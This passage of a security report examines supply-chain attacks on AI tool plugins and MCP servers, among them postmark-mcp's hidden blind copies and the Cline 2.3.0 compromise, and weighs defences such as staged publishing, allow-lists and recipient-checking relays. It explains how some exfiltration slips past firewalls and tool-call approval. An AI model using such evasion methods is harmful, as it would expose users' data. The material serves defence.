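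An attestation shows where a release came from, but not whether anyone intended harm. In 2026, an attacker ran code inside the release workflow of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and stole the workflow's identity token. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a common standard for build provenance, the attacker published 84 malicious packages whose valid attestations named the correct repository and workflow. A dishonest publisher can also get a valid attestation for malicious code by building it in the usual way.

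The link to a repository can be wrong. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that npm identified repositories only by name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, an attacker could register the old name and publish the package with a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October 2026. It is unknown whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

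A missing attestation can still be a useful warning. Cline suddenly switched from automated publishing with attestations to a manual release for version 2.3.0, which StepSecurity calls a strong indicator of a compromise. An optional pnpm rule blocks a version if an earlier version of the same package had stronger evidence of its origin, so it should have blocked Cline 2.3.0.

Santos-Grueiro found that, with pnpm 10, this rule blocked the installation of 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 7.6% of 997 recently updated ones. Fourteen of the 16 blocked popular packages depended on semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of semver.

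The rule can flag an attack only if the package's earlier releases had evidence that a later release could lack. That was true of 17.5% of 1,654 attacked npm packages, and the rule would have flagged at most 12% of the malicious versions. It flagged 17 of the 41 reconstructed releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding their own evidence. The rule flagged none of the 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through a project's own trusted publisher.

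The rule works better as a supplement to a waiting period. It flagged 17 of the 41 releases, including all five that would have outlasted a strict one-day wait, so the two controls together would have kept out all 41. If the rule blocks a legitimate release, it is safer to exempt only that exact version, because exempting every version of the package also lets in a later malicious one.

Publishers can require a person to approve each release. Under npm's staged publishing, available since May 2026, a new version becomes public only after a maintainer confirms it with a second login factor. If Cline had required this, someone with only its stolen token could have prepared version 2.3.0 but not released it. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp's developer, who could have approved his own malicious version. Staged publishing is currently optional. The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install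 Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, npm will block direct publishing with access tokens that bypass the second factor.

### Turning off installation scripts

Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm doesn't run the installation scripts of dependencies unless the user has approved them. This change would probably have stopped Cline 2.3.0 from installing OpenClaw and the imitation Postgres server from sending out details of the machine. It doesn't block code that runs later, so it wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp's copying or the MemTensor plugin's search for passwords.

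The control depends on people looking at a script before they approve it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*, McCarty predicts that many developers will approve blocked scripts without looking, because they want their build to finish. He also expects honest publishers to find odd-looking workarounds, which would make real malware harder to spot. He made both predictions before npm 12 was released.

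### Internal mirrors and builds from source

An internal mirror is a company's own copy of selected packages. Employees' computers and build machines can install only from the mirror, and somebody has to approve each version before it appears there. Help Net Security reports that Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends this in response to the attack on Microsoft's agent-framework. At a company with a mirror, the malicious versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 would have reached users only if somebody had added them or the mirror had copied new releases automatically.

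A mirror or proxy can also enforce a waiting period for every download that passes through it, even if an employee forgets to set one. If the company blocks direct access to the public registries, this includes any MCP server that a desktop assistant's start command fetches. But the mirror then becomes a valuable target itself. Isaac Evans, the head of Semgrep, expects attackers to turn to private repositories as public ones become harder to abuse.

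The person who approves packages can sometimes find a good reason to reject one without reading its code. An approver who had asked Postmark about postmark-mcp, or looked for a link to it in the official documentation, would have had such a reason before the malicious version existed.

A company can also build a server from its public source code. Building Postmark's official server from GitHub would have avoided the extra line in postmark-mcp, and building flatmap-stream from its public source would have avoided the malicious code in that package.

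Building from source is especially useful for a remote MCP server. If the publisher offers the source code, a company can do the following:

1. Choose a version of the source and review it.
2. Build it with a lock file and record the hash of the result.
3. Run it on the company's own machines and connect the AI application to that copy.
4. Repeat the review before each update.

Running a local copy of the server from its published source gives the company files it can examine and prevents the publisher from treating one customer differently. This protection depends on the source being complete and the reviewer noticing any harmful code in it. A local copy that keeps fetching instructions from the publisher's server would bring back much of the problem. Many publishers that run remote servers don't release the source, so their customers don't have this option.

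### Isolation, permissions and short-lived credentials

Isolation limits what a plugin can reach. If a company had run the MemTensor plugin in a container that held only one folder and one access key, the malware's search for GitHub, AWS and Slack credentials would have found at most that key. The malware could still have collected the user's prompts, because the plugin needs them to work.

Errico and colleagues point out that network isolation gives limited protection if an agent talks to several MCP servers. The agent can pass output from a server without internet access to one that has it, and the data can then leave. The researchers suggest connecting fewer tools and giving each user's connection only the permissions it needs.

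Least privilege, the principle of giving a plugin only the permissions it needs, would have prevented a malicious email plugin from reading customer files or deleting a database. But it would not have stopped postmark-mcp from copying emails, because the malicious code used only the permission to send email, which the plugin needed to do its job.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use what the plugin steals. Paulsen recommends credentials that expire within an hour and build environments that the company deletes after each job. These measures are weaker against a payload that runs at every call or every start, because it can steal each new credential. The malware in agent-framework also tried to request new tokens from cloud services. Paulsen concludes that a build system that can request tokens is itself a credential, so a company needs to restrict which tokens each machine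 can get.

All of this is expert advice. No one seems to have published measurements of how much harm isolation or short-lived credentials have prevented in attacks on AI tool plugins.

### Outbound allow-lists and checks on recipients

An outbound allow-list lets a program contact only the addresses on the list. The agent-framework malware sent stolen credentials to webhook.site, a public service that receives web requests. An allow-list that limited the build machine to PyPI and the company's cloud provider would have blocked that request, even on the first day of the attack.

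Logging connections without blocking them is less disruptive, but it only helps after a malicious connection has been made. GitHub offers a technical preview of a firewall for its automated workflows. The firewall currently records all outbound traffic, according to GitHub, which plans to add blocking later.

An allow-list would have failed against postmark-mcp:

1. A user asks an assistant to email a customer, and the model calls the tool with the customer's address.
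2. The plugin adds the developer's address as a blind copy.
3. The plugin sends the message to Postmark's email service, which has to be on the allow-list for the plugin to work.
4. Postmark delivers the message to both addresses.

In step 3, the firewall allows the plugin's connection because it is a normal one to a permitted address. The plugin never contacts the developer's domain, because Postmark's servers deliver the copy. A company's email filter may also miss the copy, which doesn't pass through the company's mail server.

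A rule on recipients could catch it by letting a message from the plugin through only if every recipient, including anyone blind-copied, is also listed in the tool call. Here, the tool call lists only the customer, but the message is also addressed to the developer, so the rule blocks it. For an assistant that writes only to colleagues, a simpler rule could allow only addresses at the company's own domain.

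It is essential to check the message after the plugin has handled it. Gaire and colleagues suggest that the host application enforce policy by intercepting tool calls and asking for approval. This is a sensible way to stop the model from deleting a file by mistake, but the host sees the call in step 1, when the customer is still the only recipient. Even a user who carefully reviewed every call would have approved every email that postmark-mcp copied.

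A company could instead run a small relay between the plugin and Postmark. The relay holds the access key for the email service, compares the recipients and forwards the message if they match. The plugin never receives the key, so it can send email only through the relay.

This kind of check also works against conditional payloads that a tester might never trigger. The relay checks every real message, so it would block the first copy whenever the condition was met, even if nobody knew the condition in advance.

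Someone has to write a rule for each sensitive action a plugin can take. A payment tool needs a check on the payee and the amount, and a file-sharing tool needs one on who gets access. A rule limiting who can receive email doesn't stop a plugin from changing the text of a message to a permitted recipient. If the plugin runs on the publisher's server, the user can't put a checking relay between it and the email service. The email service itself would have to do the check, if it offers one.

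### Which control would have stopped which attack

The table shows how the main controls would have applied to five of the documented attacks. Its entries are inferred from the published timelines and descriptions and have not been tested.

| Control | postmark-mcp | Cline 2.3.0 | MemTensor plugin | Microsoft agent-framework | skills.sh clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin to a clean version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only copies from before the harmful changes |
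| Pinned tool descriptions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Strict seven-day wait | No, about a day short | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusing weaker evidence of origin | Unlikely | Yes | Possibly | Unknown | Does not apply |
| Installation scripts off | No | Yes | No | No | Only the script added on 30 July |
| Build from the official source | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Isolation with few credentials | No | Limits the damage | Protects other passwords, not prompts | Limits the theft | Limits the theft |
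| Outbound allow-list | No | No | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Recipient check after the plugin | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The allow-list fails for Cline because the script fetched OpenClaw from npm, and a machine that installs npm packages has to be able to contact npm. Pinning would work less well in practice than its row suggests, because the row assumes that the user already had a clean version and didn't update during the attack. A new user who pinned the latest release during that time would have pinned the malware.

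Reasonable protections for a plugin that sends email would be a build from the official source, a waiting period before installing updates, and a check on each email's recipients. A coding agent with many packages also needs the waiting period, but would benefit more from isolation and an allow-list for outbound connections.

### After somebody finds the malware

Removing a package from a registry leaves existing copies running, as happened with postmark-mcp. Updating may also leave unwanted software behind. Cline's corrected version replaced the malicious release, but users had to check for OpenClaw separately and uninstall it if they didn't want it.

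A company therefore has to find the affected machines first, and searching its software bills of materials (SBOMs) can help. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells software composition analysis (SCA), describes using it to identify hosts, containers and build environments with a compromised package. The search should also cover the settings of AI applications, because the command that starts an MCP server may be the only record that someone used that server.

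The next step is to isolate the affected machines. For agent-framework, StepSecurity advises rebuilding them from a clean base and pinning the package to 1.26.0, the last clean release. Deleting only the known malicious files is riskier because the malware may have changed something else.

The company then has to revoke every credential that the plugin could have read. OX Security recommends treating all secrets reachable from an affected machine as compromised. With an email plugin, this includes passwords and reset links in messages, even those for unrelated services.

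Replacing stored secrets doesn't cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued, and a cloud provider may accept those tokens until they expire. StepSecurity therefore advises teams to review which workflows may request tokens, which outside identities their cloud accounts trust and what permissions those identities have. Removing an unnecessary permission can stop an attacker from getting new access even if an old token is still valid.

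Cline deleted the wrong token, which shows why it is also important to confirm that the old credentials no longer work. GitHub has since added a way to revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials in an enterprise at once, without having to identify the stolen one. An npm token like Cline's is separate and needs its own check.
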